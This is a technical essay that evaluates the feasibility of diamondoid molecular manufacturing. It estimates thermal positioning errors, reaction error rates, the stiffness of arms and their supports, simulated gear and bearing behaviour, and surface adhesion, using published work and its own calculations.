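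Even a stiff arm cannot position a tool accurately if the tool itself bends too easily. Drexler estimated a sideways stiffness of about 6 N/m for the tip of a simple, long, thin hydrogen-removing tool. Even if the arm were perfectly rigid, that tip would stray more than 0.1 nm about once in 1,400 times (own calculation). He proposed bracing the base of the tool, which would raise the stiffness to 65 N/m. Peng and colleagues found that a crossbar halved the positional uncertainty of their germanium tool in its weakest direction, equivalent to making it four times stiffer there.

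### Unwanted reactions

A perfectly positioned tool can still fail if heat starts the wrong reaction. The carbon pair might rotate, the tool might rearrange itself, or a hydrogen atom might hop to a neighbouring site. Making the arm stiffer will not prevent changes inside the tool or the surface. They depend on the energy barrier and the temperature, through the Arrhenius equation:

rate = A·e^(−E/kT)

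Here E is the height of the barrier and A is the number of attempts per second, about 10¹³ for vibrating atoms. With a barrier of 0.5 eV, an unwanted reaction would happen about 40,000 times a second at 300 K. At 77 K the rate would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ per second, or less than once in a trillion years (own calculations). Cooling with liquid nitrogen slows this reaction by a factor of about 10²⁴, although it only halves thermal displacement.

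At room temperature, a one-microsecond operation would have a 4% chance of triggering that reaction. Reducing the chance to 10⁻¹⁵ would require a barrier of about 1.3 eV, or 51 kT, which is close to Drexler's rule of thumb. A loaded tool that waited one second before use would need a barrier of about 1.7 eV to keep the chance that low (own calculations). Designers therefore have to consider how long a reactive tool waits as well as what happens when it touches the surface.

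If the true energy barrier to a reaction is 0.1 eV lower than the calculated one, the reaction is nearly 50 times faster at 300 K (own calculation). Errors of that size are common in quantum-chemical calculations, so designers need barriers well above the minimum required.

### What the tool calculations found

Researchers have used quantum chemistry to design several tools for carrying carbon. In *Design and Analysis of a Molecular Tool for Carbon Transfer in Mechanosynthesis* (2005), Damian Allis and Drexler described one called DC10c, a stiff hydrocarbon that holds a pair of carbon atoms by strained bonds. Once the pair leaves, electrons in the empty tool spread around a ring, which avoids leaving highly reactive unused bonds.

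For a transfer to succeed, the pair must stay on the workpiece when the tool withdraws. Allis and Drexler calculated that moving a pair to graphene-, nanotube- or diamond-like targets would release more than 0.261 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules on average, or about 63 kT at room temperature. They judged this compatible with one failed transfer in about 10²⁴. That rate covers only failures to leave the pair on the workpiece, and excludes placing the pair on the wrong atom or damaging the tool.

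In a talk that Christine summarised in *Molecular tool for carbon transfer in mechanosynthesis*, Drexler argued that small modelling errors matter less in a molecular machine than in a liquid, because reactive molecules cannot meet by accident. He said that if the errors did matter, users could run the tool colder or accept lower reliability. He treated rearrangement of the tool itself as a separate problem. DC10c also holds its carbon pair well clear of its body. This partly answers an early objection from the chemist Richard Smalley, who argued in a published exchange with Drexler that manipulator "fingers" would be too fat to control a reaction. Jones, otherwise a critic, wrote on Soft Machines that the DC10c paper was encouraging and praised its use of state-of-the-art methods.

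Peng and colleagues simulated tools containing silicon, germanium and tin. The silicon tool could place a pair controllably at 80 K but not at 300 K. The germanium tool still worked at 300 K, and in simulation it placed two pairs with a gap between them, then filled the gap with a third. The tin tool deposited its pair reliably, but its tin atoms tended to be drawn towards the surface and it came away distorted, so it would be of little use in a factory, where tools must work repeatedly.

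In *Horizontal Ge-Substituted Polymantane-Based C2 Dimer Placement Tooltip Motifs for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2006), Freitas, Allis and Merkle searched more widely, examining 24 germanium-based tools. They calculated the energy of each transfer, compared the tools' shapes and vibrational stability, and looked for "pathological" structures, unwanted arrangements that a tool could take.

Freitas and Merkle then extended the work from single tools to a whole set. The Kurzweil Library's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory* describes nine tools, developed over three years of modelling and made only of carbon, hydrogen and germanium. Freitas and Merkle's 2012 patent, *Positional Diamondoid Mechanosynthesis*, explains how the tools would collect molecules from a supply surface, transfer them to the workpiece and then be ready for recharging. The same methods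 could make more of the tools. This makes the proposal much more complete, but recharging and tool-making must also be reliable.

### What the calculations leave out

Simulations that follow atoms with quantum mechanics take a lot of computing time and usually cover only picoseconds (millionths of a microsecond). The work by Peng and colleagues took more than 100,000 processor hours for a surface of 200 atoms, according to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*. The unwanted reaction with a 0.5 eV barrier happens every 25 microseconds on average at 300 K, so a ten-picosecond run would have a 1 in 2.5 million chance of including it (own calculation). A successful run at 300 K is therefore good evidence that the intended reaction can work, but weak evidence that it fails only once in 10⁸ or 10¹⁵ attempts.

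Researchers can calculate the barriers to rare reactions directly, but only for reactions they have thought of. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* calls for a comprehensive list of the unwanted states a workpiece could enter and the barriers to reaching each one. It also warns that a small change in a tool's tilt may alter the barriers and the energy released. For laboratory work, it calls for a microscope that can return a tool to the same position to within 0.02 to 0.05 nm, several times tighter than Drexler's typical tolerance.

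Each bond also releases energy as it forms, which briefly makes the reaction site much hotter than its surroundings, so the Arrhenius rate for a room-temperature surface no longer applies. Freitas quotes a proposal by the chemist William Goddard to simulate a simple assembler at work, including the vibrations caused by these bursts of energy. The simulations had apparently not begun by 1998. Testing one reaction at a time on a small, cool surface does not capture such heating and vibration.

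### How errors accumulate

In molecular construction, slight inaccuracies do not add up along the product as they can in a stack of machined parts. Freitas and Merkle include the argument that atoms in strong materials are either bonded or not, so each step either succeeds or fails completely. The encyclopedia AccessScience compares this to digital logic, where a slightly imperfect voltage still counts as a one or a zero, but restricts the claim to suitable choices of product. Failed steps still accumulate, and a wrong bond may spoil the site for the next step.

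If each operation fails independently with probability p, the chance of completing N operations without a fault is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np) when p is small

Biostasis calls a 90% success rate impressive chemistry but inadequate for long sequences. At that rate per step, a product is more likely than not to contain a fault after seven steps, and only about 1 in 200 products would be perfect after 50 (own calculations).

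| Product | Atoms | Faults at 1 in 10⁴ | Faults at 1 in 10⁸ | Faults at 1 in 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's arm | 4 million | 400 | 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Minimal assembler | 20 million | 2,000 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Proposed medical robot, 1 micrometre wide | 18 billion | 1.8 million | 180 | 0.00002 |
| One kilogram of diamond | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 50 billion |

*Average number of faults per product, assuming one operation per atom and no repair. Own calculations. The first three atom counts come from Freitas and from Freitas and Merkle.*

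An error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would make small machines almost perfect, but a kilogram of product would still contain billions of faults. Large products would need spare parts and designs that tolerate a few misplaced atoms. The table's estimates are optimistic, because placing one atom may also involve removing hydrogen, recharging the tool and capping the new surface. Five operations per atom would mean five times as many faults.

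Faults would slow self-copying machines but not necessarily stop them. If each minimal assembler contained an average of 0.2 faults, about 18% of copies would be faulty. Freitas describes a population of assemblers doubling 48 times. If every faulty copy stopped working, the population would still grow by 82% per generation, but after 48 generations it would be about 1% as large as one without faults (own calculation).

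### Checking and repair

The later arm was supposed to need little sensing, unlike the machines in Drexler's 1981 proposal, which is why its error rate had to be so low. With inspection, the arm could tolerate a much higher failure rate. If one operation in ten fails, but a check misses only one failure in a million and the machine can try again, the rate of undetected errors is about 10⁻⁷ and each site needs 1.1 attempts on average (own calculations).

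Retrying works if the tool failed to react. If it made a strong bond in the wrong place, another tool has to break that bond without damaging its neighbours. Even if only one failure in a thousand could not be undone, a 10% failure rate would leave one permanently damaged site for every 10,000 operations, which is no better than the ribosome's error rate (own calculation).

Inspection also complicates mass production. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes a factory in which all the machines making the same block can follow a single stream of instructions, provided they do not correct errors during fabrication. If the machines check each step, some have to repeat it while others are ready to continue. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects checks after every step to be essential at first, but thinks eliminating them is probably key to running huge numbers of machines in parallel.

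Repeating failed steps need not cause a severe delay. If a million machines all waited until every one had succeeded, a 10% failure rate would require about seven rounds per step (own calculation). It would be harder to give each machine a sensor that could detect a misplaced atom and a way to skip instructions it did not need.

A factory could instead inspect finished blocks and discard the bad ones. For blocks of 10,000 atoms, an error rate of 10⁻⁵ would leave about 90% usable. The factory design uses much larger blocks, 200 nm across, and a solid diamond block of that size contains about 1.4 billion atoms. At one error in 10⁸, each block would have 14 faults on average, so the factory would discard almost all of them. At one in 10¹⁰, about 87% would have no faults (own calculations).

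## How stiff a whole machine can be

The error rates for Drexler's arm all depend on one stiffness, 25 N/m. In a working machine, the stiffness between tool and target depends on every part from the tool, through the arm and its base, to whatever holds the workpiece.

### Bending a bar

The simplest model of an arm is a square bar fixed at one end. Suppose a force F pushes sideways on the free end of a bar of length L and thickness w. At a distance x from the fixed end, the force has a leverage of L − x, so the bar there has to resist a bending moment of F(L − x). It curves until its elasticity balances the moment, which happens at a curvature of

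F(L − x)/(E·I)

Here E is Young's modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists stretching. I describes how the cross-section is spread around the bar's centre line and equals w⁴/12 for a square. Adding up the curvature along the bar gives its slope at each point, and adding up the slope gives the sideways movement of the free end, FL³/(3EI). The stiffness is the force divided by this movement:

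k_s = 3EI/L³ = E·w⁴/(4L³)

Thickness matters most in the formula. A thicker bar has more material, and much of it lies further from the centre line, where it stretches more and resists bending with more leverage.

| Bar | Thickness and length | Stiffness (N/m) | σ at 300 K (nm) | Chance of being more than 0.1 nm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 20 nm × 100 nm | 42 | 0.010 | 1 × 10⁻²² |
| Diamond, ten times smaller | 2 nm × 10 nm | 4.2 | 0.031 | 1 in 160 |
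| Protein-like material | 20 nm × 100 nm | 0.04 | 0.32 | 95% |

*Own calculations, with a Young's modulus of 1.05 × 10¹² N/m² for diamond and 10⁹ N/m² for the protein-like material. σ is the thermal displacement in one direction; the last column counts both sideways directions.*

When every dimension shrinks tenfold, w⁴ falls by a factor of 10,000 and L³ by a factor of 1,000, so the stiffness falls tenfold. Freitas gives the same rough scaling for Drexler's arm. So smaller machines are less accurate, even when they are made of the same diamond. A bar as soft as protein would shake by about two bond lengths. The bar would have to be about 32 nm thick to reach the 0.25 N/m that Drexler's 2015 design for soft building blocks requires (own calculation).

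The formula treats diamond as a continuous solid, ignoring its individual atoms. Rintamaki would abandon such models at the nanoscale even if the alternatives took far more computing. By his account, *Nanosystems* defends them for mechanical parts much larger than atoms. The larger diamond bar is about 130 bond lengths thick, so the formula should work well for it. The smaller one is 13 bond lengths thick and has a large share of its atoms at the surface, so 4.2 N/m is a rough estimate. It is somewhat more credible because the carbon nanotubes that Tepsic and colleagues measured had a modulus close to diamond's, even though their walls were only a few atoms thick.

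### A chain of springs

When several parts connect end to end, the same force passes through all of them and each gives way by its own amount. The movements add up, so

1/k = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + 1/k₃ + …

The combined stiffness is always lower than that of the softest part. If Drexler's arm carried his simple, thin hydrogen-removing tool, which has a stiffness of 6 N/m, their combined stiffness would be 4.8 N/m. Doubling the arm's stiffness would raise this to only 5.4 N/m (own calculations).

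The braced version of the tool is much stiffer, at 65 N/m. But the tool and arm are only half of the chain that determines the tool's position relative to the workpiece. The table also includes a frame that connects the two and a holder for the workpiece, on the assumption that each has the same stiffness as the arm.

| Parts included | Combined stiffness (N/m) | Chance of being more than 0.1 nm off |
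|---|---|---|
| Arm | 25 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Arm and braced tool | 18 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Arm, tool and frame | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Arm, tool, frame and workpiece holder | 7.4 | 1 in 7,500 |

*Own calculations at 300 K. The stiffnesses of the frame and holder are assumptions.*

Every part of this machine is at least as stiff as the arm, but a large error is more than a billion times as likely in the whole machine as in the arm alone.

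Tilting at the base of an arm is worse than sliding because the arm's length magnifies it. If the base rotates by a small angle θ, in radians, the tip of an arm of length L moves sideways by θL. A tilt of 0.06° moves the tip of a 100 nm arm by 0.1 nm. A base with rotational stiffness k_θ (torque per radian) has the same effect at the tip as a spring of stiffness k_θ/L².

Suppose the base rests on two elastic pads, one on each side. If the pads are 30 nm apart, each needs a stiffness of about 560 N/m to provide 25 N/m at the tip. That is stiffer than a single carbon–carbon bond, although many bonds side by side could supply it. If the pads are 100 nm apart, 50 N/m each is enough. A solid mounting would also flex slightly. If the 42 N/m bar extended from a deep block of diamond, flexing in the block where the two met would reduce the stiffness at the tip to about 35 N/m (own calculations).

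The same leverage affects the workpiece. A narrow product built upwards from a small attachment will sway more as it gets taller, even if the arm is perfectly steady.

### Drexler's arm

In a 1991 description quoted by Freitas and Merkle, Drexler said he wanted his arms "thick and stubby" for stiffness. The arm is still complicated. According to Freitas, a threaded section in the middle screws in and out to change the arm's length between 90 and 100 nm. Two pairs of slanted rotary joints, one near the base and one near the tip, let the arm bend and twist. Drive shafts 1.5 nm thick run up from the base and turn the joints through gears, and clutches lock the shafts after a counted number of turns.

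The gearing lets the arm adjust its length in steps of about 0.001 nm, because a shaft has to turn about 700 times to turn the threaded section once, which lengthens the arm by 0.5 nm. Heat moves the tip more than ten times as far as one of these steps. The arm's flexibility therefore limits its accuracy, and finer gears would not help.

A solid diamond rod 100 nm long would have a stiffness of about 125 N/m if it were 30 nm wide, Freitas and Merkle's figure for the arm, or 230 N/m at Freitas's 35 nm. The 7 nm tool channel would reduce this by less than 1%, because material near the centre adds little stiffness. The claimed 25 N/m therefore leaves at least four-fifths of the arm's total flex for its joints, gears and thinner walls (own calculations). That is a sensible allowance, but the joints could use it up, because they need surfaces that turn against each other without bonding, and such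 contacts are much softer than solid diamond.

The calculation does not include the base. Freitas and Merkle raise the atom count from four million to about ten million to allow for support structures, but this does not account for how much those structures bend.

Jones warned on Soft Machines that even diamond may not be stiff enough for machinery that depends on close tolerances. He had watched simulations made with software from Nanorex, which developed design tools for molecular machines. The parts wobbled visibly even though the software held them fixed at certain points. He pointed out that a real machine's supports would wobble too, and asked for simulations of reasonably complex machines in which heat shakes both the mechanism and its supports.

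Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* already answers Jones's concerns about positional uncertainty rigorously. It does so for a part of known stiffness, but Jones's objection is about the stiffness of the parts the book leaves out, and the chain calculation suggests that those parts matter a great deal. The calculation doesn't show that the machine is impossible, because a base can be much wider than the arm it carries. Someone still has to design that base and fit thousands of drive shafts, supply channels and neighbouring arms around it.

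### The motor's narrow gap

The electric motor in *Nanosystems* is a good test of whether tolerances matter outside the tool tip. Jones describes it as a Van de Graaff generator run backwards. Its moving parts pick up and lose electric charge as they pass materials that hold electrons with different strengths. If the metal surfaces touched, they would probably stick and ruin the motor, so the design leaves a small gap that electrons cross by quantum tunnelling.

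Tunnelling current falls exponentially as the gap widens. For a typical energy barrier of 5 eV, each additional 0.1 nm reduces the current about tenfold (own calculation). Jones concluded that the motor needs very precise positioning, which thermal noise makes difficult.

Vibration alone might be tolerable. If the parts on either side of the gap had a combined stiffness of 10 N/m, a typical thermal displacement would raise or lower the current by a factor of about 1.6. At 1 N/m, the factor would be about 4. Vibration would raise the average current, because narrowing the gap adds more current than widening it by the same amount removes (own calculations). A permanent positioning error is more dangerous. A support that sits 0.2 nm too far out would cut the current a hundredfold, and one 0.2 nm too far in could bring the metals close enough to stick.

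Jones also noted that the book does not specify the motor's materials and that metals at this scale may not keep their shape. He called for a design that specified every atom. Years later, in an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, he said that Nanorex's software had brought some progress on thermal noise, friction and the stability of parts, but that the work seemed to have stopped around 2008. He knew of no progress on the motor.

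### Gears and pumps on a computer

Molecular dynamics simulations calculate the force on every atom, move each atom a tiny distance, and repeat this millions of times. Because every atom vibrates, the simulations can show kinds of flexing that a formula for a bar leaves out.

William Goddard's group at the California Institute of Technology ran the best-known early tests. *Molecular mechanics and molecular dynamics analysis of Drexler-Merkle gears and neon pump* (1998) covers a pump for neon atoms and two planetary gears, in which small gears roll around a central one inside a ring. The group drove these designs with a sudden spin, a constant speed, and a constant torque applied from rest.

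The first planetary gear had 3,557 atoms and twelve moving parts in a cylinder 4.3 nm across. Freitas reports that it worked at its intended speed, below a billion turns per second (1 GHz). It started at room temperature, took a few turns to engage, and then ran steadily at about 400 K. Near 100 GHz it became unstable and its thin outer ring wiggled violently, but it did not fly apart. A second version, with 4,235 atoms, was more stable but still slipped too much at the highest speeds.

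Freitas expects that in a real machine the ring would be part of a larger wall, which would hold it firmly. He is probably right, because stiffness depends strongly on thickness, but the simulation did not include the wall. The 6,165-atom pump is harder to excuse, because although it moved neon, its rotor deformed in ways that could make it unstable at low speeds as well as high ones.

NASA's Ames Research Center simulated gears that looked easier to make, with carbon nanotubes as shafts and small ring-shaped molecules as teeth. NASA Tech Briefs' *Gears Based on Carbon Nanotubes* (2005) reports that no bonds or teeth should break below at least 3,000 K, but that the gears would stop working well somewhere between 600 and 1,000 K. The teeth slipped past each other when the rotational energy was enough to tilt a tooth by 20°, and they meshed again when the gears slowed down. Flexibility therefore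 limited the gears at a much lower temperature than bond strength did. Room temperature is well below the range where these gears failed, which is encouraging for gears, but a tool that places atoms can tolerate far less wobble.

Nanorex's simulations covered very short times. In Foresight Institute's *Differential gear simulated, Drexler joins Nanorex*, Nanorex founder Mark Sims says a differential gear designed by Drexler and Merkle accelerated from rest to 60 GHz in 65 picoseconds. He stopped the run before the gear reached its full speed of 100 GHz. At constant acceleration, the gear would have turned about twice in those 65 picoseconds (own calculation).

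A video of a bearing from *Nanosystems*, made with Nanorex's software, shows how such work can mislead. The shaft turns once every 200 picoseconds and looks steady. The blog post *Molecular dynamics simulation of small bearing design* (2006) originally presented the video as a room-temperature simulation, but an update says the visible vibrations correspond to only about 70 K. At 300 K they would be about twice as large (own calculation). The update also says the bearing still works at room temperature, but gives no measurements.

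The most carefully documented room-temperature test is a later simulation reported in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (Hogg, Moses and Allis, 2017). It modeled a small diamond rotor suspended between two single-bond axles in a diamond housing. The structure of 10,345 atoms measured about 4 × 7 × 7 nm. In five 5-nanosecond runs at 300 K, the rotor kept spinning with no significant loss of speed. The simulation froze 514 atoms in the housing's stem to keep the housing in place.

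The rotor also tilted back and forth about 100 billion times a second. That frequency and the rotor's mass imply a typical tilt of roughly 5 or 6 degrees in any one direction, which would move the rim by nearly 0.1 nm (own calculation, treating the rotor as a rigid disc). This tilt is harmless in a wheel that only has to spin, but it would be far too much for the joint of a positioning arm. A bearing that turns very easily may therefore be a poor choice for a joint that has to stay still in every other direction.

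Thermal motion disrupts loosely supported parts more. *Mechanical transmission of rotational motion between molecular-scale gears* (2019) simulated gears made of single molecules lying on a surface. Random rotation dominated at 100 K, and the temperature had to be lowered to 10 K before one gear clearly drove another. These molecules had no rigid axle or housing, so they are a poor guide to diamondoid gears, but they show what happens when the mounting is too flexible.

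Simulations still commonly use idealised supports. *Effect of Lubricants on the Rotational Transmission between Solid-State Gears* (2021) simulated two diamond gears, each about 12 nm across and 2 nm thick, and confined them with an artificial plane. In 2025, a foundation released MSEP, a free program conceived by Drexler for designing and simulating molecular machines. Its virtual motors supply power, and anchors and springs constrain the parts, according to MSEP Foundation's *MSEP.one Launch Announcement* (2025). A spring is better than a fixed anchor because a designer can give it the stiffness of a plausible mounting, but nobody has designed the structure it represents. In his launch essay, *MSEP*, Drexler warns that novices can easily build structures that silently break the conditions under which the model is valid.

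Simulations of surfaces have become more realistic than simulations of machines. *Development and application of a machine learning potential for diamond surfaces* (2026) used machine learning to model the forces between atoms in a slab of diamond sliding over silicon nitride. Each simulation ran for 7 nanoseconds at 10 metres per second, a distance of 70 nm, and the pressures ranged from 0.1 to 23 gigapascals. The slabs contain no joints, gears or long levers, so the results are much more relevant to friction and wear than to Jones's question about mountings.

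None of these simulations includes a complete arm on a flexible base. Drexler's arm has nearly 400 times as many atoms as the rotor that Hogg and colleagues simulated, and one operation lasts a microsecond, 200 times as long as one of their runs. Each run took about 44 hours on a desktop computer, so at the same rate, simulating one operation of the arm would take nearly 400 years (own calculation). Supercomputers and modern graphics processors are much faster, and a shorter simulation would be enough to measure how far the tip shakes. Deciding where to put the arm's four million atoms, plus those in the base, is probably now a larger task than simulating them.

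### Ways to add stiffness

The most direct way to stiffen a machine is to make it larger. Doubling every dimension of the arm would double its stiffness to 50 N/m and reduce its chance of straying more than 0.1 nm from 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ to about 6 × 10⁻²⁷. But the arm would need eight times as many atoms and would vibrate half as fast, which limits how quickly it can move without ringing. Doubling only the thickness is more efficient. It makes a bar sixteen times stiffer with four times the material, although the joints would have to stiffen to match and fewer arms would fit side by side. Halving the length makes a bar eight times stiffer with half the material, but also halves the arm's reach (own calculations).

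Braced structures use material more efficiently because their struts stretch and compress instead of bending. A bar's stiffness along its length is E·w²/L, which is 42 N/m for a diamond strut 2 nm thick and 100 nm long. A bar of the same length would have to be ten times thicker, and use a hundred times the material, to be as stiff sideways. However, the thin strut would buckle under a push of about 1.4 nanonewtons, which leaves little margin over the one nanonewton that a reaction may need (own calculations).

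Drexler and Merkle designed a small braced platform of 2,596 atoms that could sit at the end of an arm and make the final, precise movements. In Freitas's description, eight rotating rings would move eight struts to set the platform's position and angle. Six rigid struts would be enough to control it, and the designers added two for stiffness. Drexler said the main difficulty was providing enough range of motion without parts colliding or bonds straining too far. A platform like this can replace a soft wrist, but it is still mounted on the arm and the base, so it can't correct for their random motion.

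Cooling reduces the thermal motion of every part at once. At 77 K, the four-part chain with a stiffness of 7.4 N/m would stray more than 0.1 nm with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 1 in 7,500 at room temperature (own calculation). A cooled factory would need refrigeration and a way to remove the heat that its machines produce. Some proposed uses don't allow cooling. Freitas, for example, describes Drexler's arm as sealed so that it could operate inside the human body, at 310 K. NASA Tech Briefs suggests controlling the temperature of nanotube gears with coolant gases, and *The Molecular Dynamics of Carbon Nanotube Gears in He and Ne Atomspheres* describes simulations in helium and neon.

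If the tool slides into a groove or rests against a stop attached directly to the workpiece holder, this guide surface bypasses most of the chain and adds its stiffness to the chain's. A guide of 20 N/m would raise the total stiffness of the four-part chain from 7.4 to 27 N/m and reduce the chance of straying more than 0.1 nm to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ (own calculation). One of Drexler and Merkle's bearings uses the same principle. Ridges on its shaft interlock with ridges on its sleeve, so it turns smoothly but strongly resists any other movement.

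Guides suit machines that repeat one motion, because each new path needs a new guide. Drexler's factory design relies heavily on such machines. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, fixed-motion mills would make most of the building blocks, up to a micrometre across, and arms would mostly assemble the blocks into larger products. The long, flexible arms would then do relatively little of the most delicate work, but the factory would contain far more surfaces in close contact, all of which would have to slide without sticking.

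## Whether surfaces stay intact, clean and separable

Stiffness can hold the closely packed surfaces of Drexler's factory in position, but it does much less to stop them from sticking together and nothing to keep out stray molecules.

### Why small parts stick

As a part shrinks, a larger share of its atoms lie at its surface. In a diamond cube 1 mm across, about one atom in two million is in the outermost layer. The share is 5% in a 10 nm cube and about a quarter in a 2 nm cube (own calculations). Shrinking a part tenfold in each dimension cuts its weight a thousandfold but its surface area only a hundredfold. The energy it can store by bending also falls a thousandfold if the bend shrinks in proportion, so a small part has less elastic energy relative to its surface area to pull it free once it touches something.

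*Nature's wiggly widgets offer nanotechnology model* (Semiconductor Digest, 2004), a review of Jones's book *Soft Machines*, quotes his description of mending a nanoscale bicycle whose parts flex, jiggle and tend to stick whenever they touch. Jones was describing a watery environment, but clean surfaces in a vacuum also attract each other, through the van der Waals force. The electrons in an atom are always spread slightly unevenly, and this constantly changing unevenness induces a matching one in nearby atoms, which pulls the atoms together. Freitas accepts that this force usually dominates the adhesion of small parts in dry or vacuum conditions.

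The energy of attraction between two atoms falls as the sixth power of the distance between them. Adding up every pair of atoms across the gap between two thick, flat solids gives an energy per unit area of

A/(12πd²)

where d is the width of the gap and A, the Hamaker constant, measures how strongly the materials attract each other. The pressure pulling the solids together is the rate at which this energy changes with distance:

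A/(6πd³)

*Stiction in surface micromachining* (Tas, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 1996) gives A as 0.4 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J for most solids and liquids. Diamond is near the top of the range, at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ J. Two flat diamond squares, 10 nm on a side and 0.3 nm apart, attract each other with a pressure of 5.9 × 10⁸ pascals, nearly 6,000 atmospheres, which amounts to a force of about 60 nanonewtons. Separating them takes 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ J, or about 2,000 kT, which heat alone will never supply (own calculations).

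| Gap (nm) | Force (nN) | Energy to separate (kT) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.165 | 350 | 7,100 |
| 0.3 | 59 | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 770 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 190 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 21 |

*Own calculations for two flat 10 nm squares, with A = 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ J.*

The result depends heavily on the gap, d, and it is not obvious where a surface made of atoms begins. Tas and colleagues use 0.165 nm for touching solids because that value reproduces many measured energies. If d is measured between the carbon layers beneath two coats of hydrogen, it is nearer 0.5 nm. The formula is therefore accurate to within a factor of several, and only measurements can reduce that uncertainty.

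Even at the middle estimate, Drexler's arm, with its stiffness of 25 N/m, could not hold a flat 10 nm face steady 0.5 nm from another, because below about 0.66 nm the attraction grows faster than the arm's resistance and the faces snap together. To separate them, the arm's base would have to retreat about 2.4 nm. The arm would then spring back and turn roughly 15,000 kT into vibration (own calculations).

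### When another formula applies

The van der Waals formula assumes that electrons on opposite sides of the gap respond to each other instantly. Across a wide gap, the time light takes to cross weakens the attraction, and the pressure falls as 1/d⁴. Physicists call this the Casimir regime. *Van der Waals and Capillary Adhesion of Microelectromechanical Systems* (DelRio, de Boer and colleagues, 2006) places this regime at gaps above 50 nm and the van der Waals formula at gaps below 10 nm, with a gradual change in between. Casimir's result for perfect mirrors does not apply to touching parts. At 0.3 nm, it would overstate the pressure on diamond by a factor of about 270 (own calculation).

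In damp air, water condenses in narrow gaps between surfaces that it wets, and its surface tension pulls the surfaces together. DelRio and colleagues calculated that at 50% humidity this force exceeds the van der Waals force between flat plates by several orders of magnitude. A sealed, dry machine avoids this force.

Chemical bonding is a greater danger. An atom at a freshly exposed diamond surface has a dangling bond, an unused bond ready to react. A 10 nm square of the (001) face, one of diamond's common crystal faces, has about 1,600 surface atoms. If every one of them bonded to an atom on a matching square opposite, the two parts would become one piece of diamond, and separating them would take about 200,000 kT, a hundred times the van der Waals figure (own calculation, an upper limit).

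Zhang, Yasui and colleagues (2024), in *Atomic observation on diamond (001) surfaces with non-contact atomic force microscopy*, measured the difference for a single atomic contact by bringing a silicon tip up to diamond at room temperature in an ultra-high vacuum. The strongest short-range pull was 0.3 nN over a hydrogen-covered surface. Over a bare surface it was 2.7 nN, because the tip bonded to the carbon. The tip still came away each time. Its cantilever was about as stiff as Drexler's arm, but it swung 16 to 20 nm either side of its resting position, which gave it ample force to break a single bond, though not hundreds at once.

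### Sticking in silicon micromachines

Tas and colleagues describe permanent sticking, which engineers call "stiction", as a notorious cause of failure in microscopic silicon devices. Many devices stick before anyone uses them, when liquid from the last etching step dries and pulls a thin beam onto the surface below. Others stick later, when a jolt or electrical attraction brings two parts into contact.

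A beam fixed at one end springs free only if bending it stores enough energy to overcome the adhesion. Tas and colleagues derive the length beyond which it stays stuck:

l = (3Et³g²/8γ)^(1/4)

Here t is the beam's thickness, g the gap beneath it, E its Young's modulus and γ the adhesion energy per unit area. With an adhesion energy of 100 millijoules per square metre (mJ/m²), even a silicon beam 10 micrometres thick over a 4-micrometre gap stays stuck to the surface below if it is longer than 310 micrometres. Because the safe length varies inversely with the fourth root of γ, a coating has to reduce adhesion sixteenfold to double that length.

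With the 88 mJ/m² from the worked example, the same formula implies that a diamond beam 10 nm thick with a 1 nm gap beneath it would stay stuck if it were longer than about 46 nm (own calculation). A thicker beam could be longer and still free itself. A freely floating part has no spring to free it, so something would have to pull it off.

Measurements of adhesion count against Freitas and Merkle's argument that atomically precise parts would avoid this sticking. DelRio and colleagues used a voltage to press silicon beams, coated to repel water, against pads of different roughness, and worked out the adhesion from how the beams bent. As the roughness increased from 2.6 to 10.3 nm, adhesion fell from 8.0 to 2.1 microjoules per square metre. *The role of van der Waals forces in adhesion of micromachined surfaces* (DelRio, de Boer, Knapp and colleagues, 2005), an earlier paper by the group,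 attributes most of the attraction on the smoother surfaces to areas that were close together but not touching. Two perfectly flat diamond faces would be close together everywhere, and by the formula they would stick about 10,000 times more strongly per unit area than the smoothest of these silicon surfaces (own calculation). The argument from atomic precision may still hold for friction, because rough surfaces can catch on each other when they slide.

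Much else about stiction depends on water and does not carry over to machinery in a vacuum, although the van der Waals force remains. When DelRio and colleagues tested beams without the water-repellent coating, adhesion rose with humidity towards 144 mJ/m², the limit set by the surface tension of water. Tas and colleagues report 60 to 270 mJ/m² for silicon surfaces that hold a film of water.

### Measurements on diamond

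The best evidence for diamond comes from *Surface chemistry and bonding configuration of ultrananocrystalline diamond surfaces* (2007), which compares several contacts made with very fine tips. The adhesion energy was 826 mJ/m² for silicon on silicon and 59 mJ/m² for a diamond tip on the etched but otherwise untreated underside of a diamond film. Treating the film with atomic hydrogen lowered the diamond value to 10 mJ/m² because hydrogen replaced the reactive groups on the surface.

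Zilibotti, Righi and Ferrario (2009), in *Ab initio study on the surface chemistry and nanotribological properties*, calculated almost the same figure, 10 mJ/m², for two flat hydrogen-covered faces 0.30 nm apart. This agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right. They warn that their method captures van der Waals attraction poorly and probably gives too low a value. The experiment used a rounded tip, and a little roughness on either surface would also have lowered its result. For two flat faces, values from 10 to 90 mJ/m² seem plausible, or 250 to 2,100 kT for the 10 nm squares (own estimate). Hydrogen prevents the faces from welding, but a designer still has to plan for the remaining attraction.

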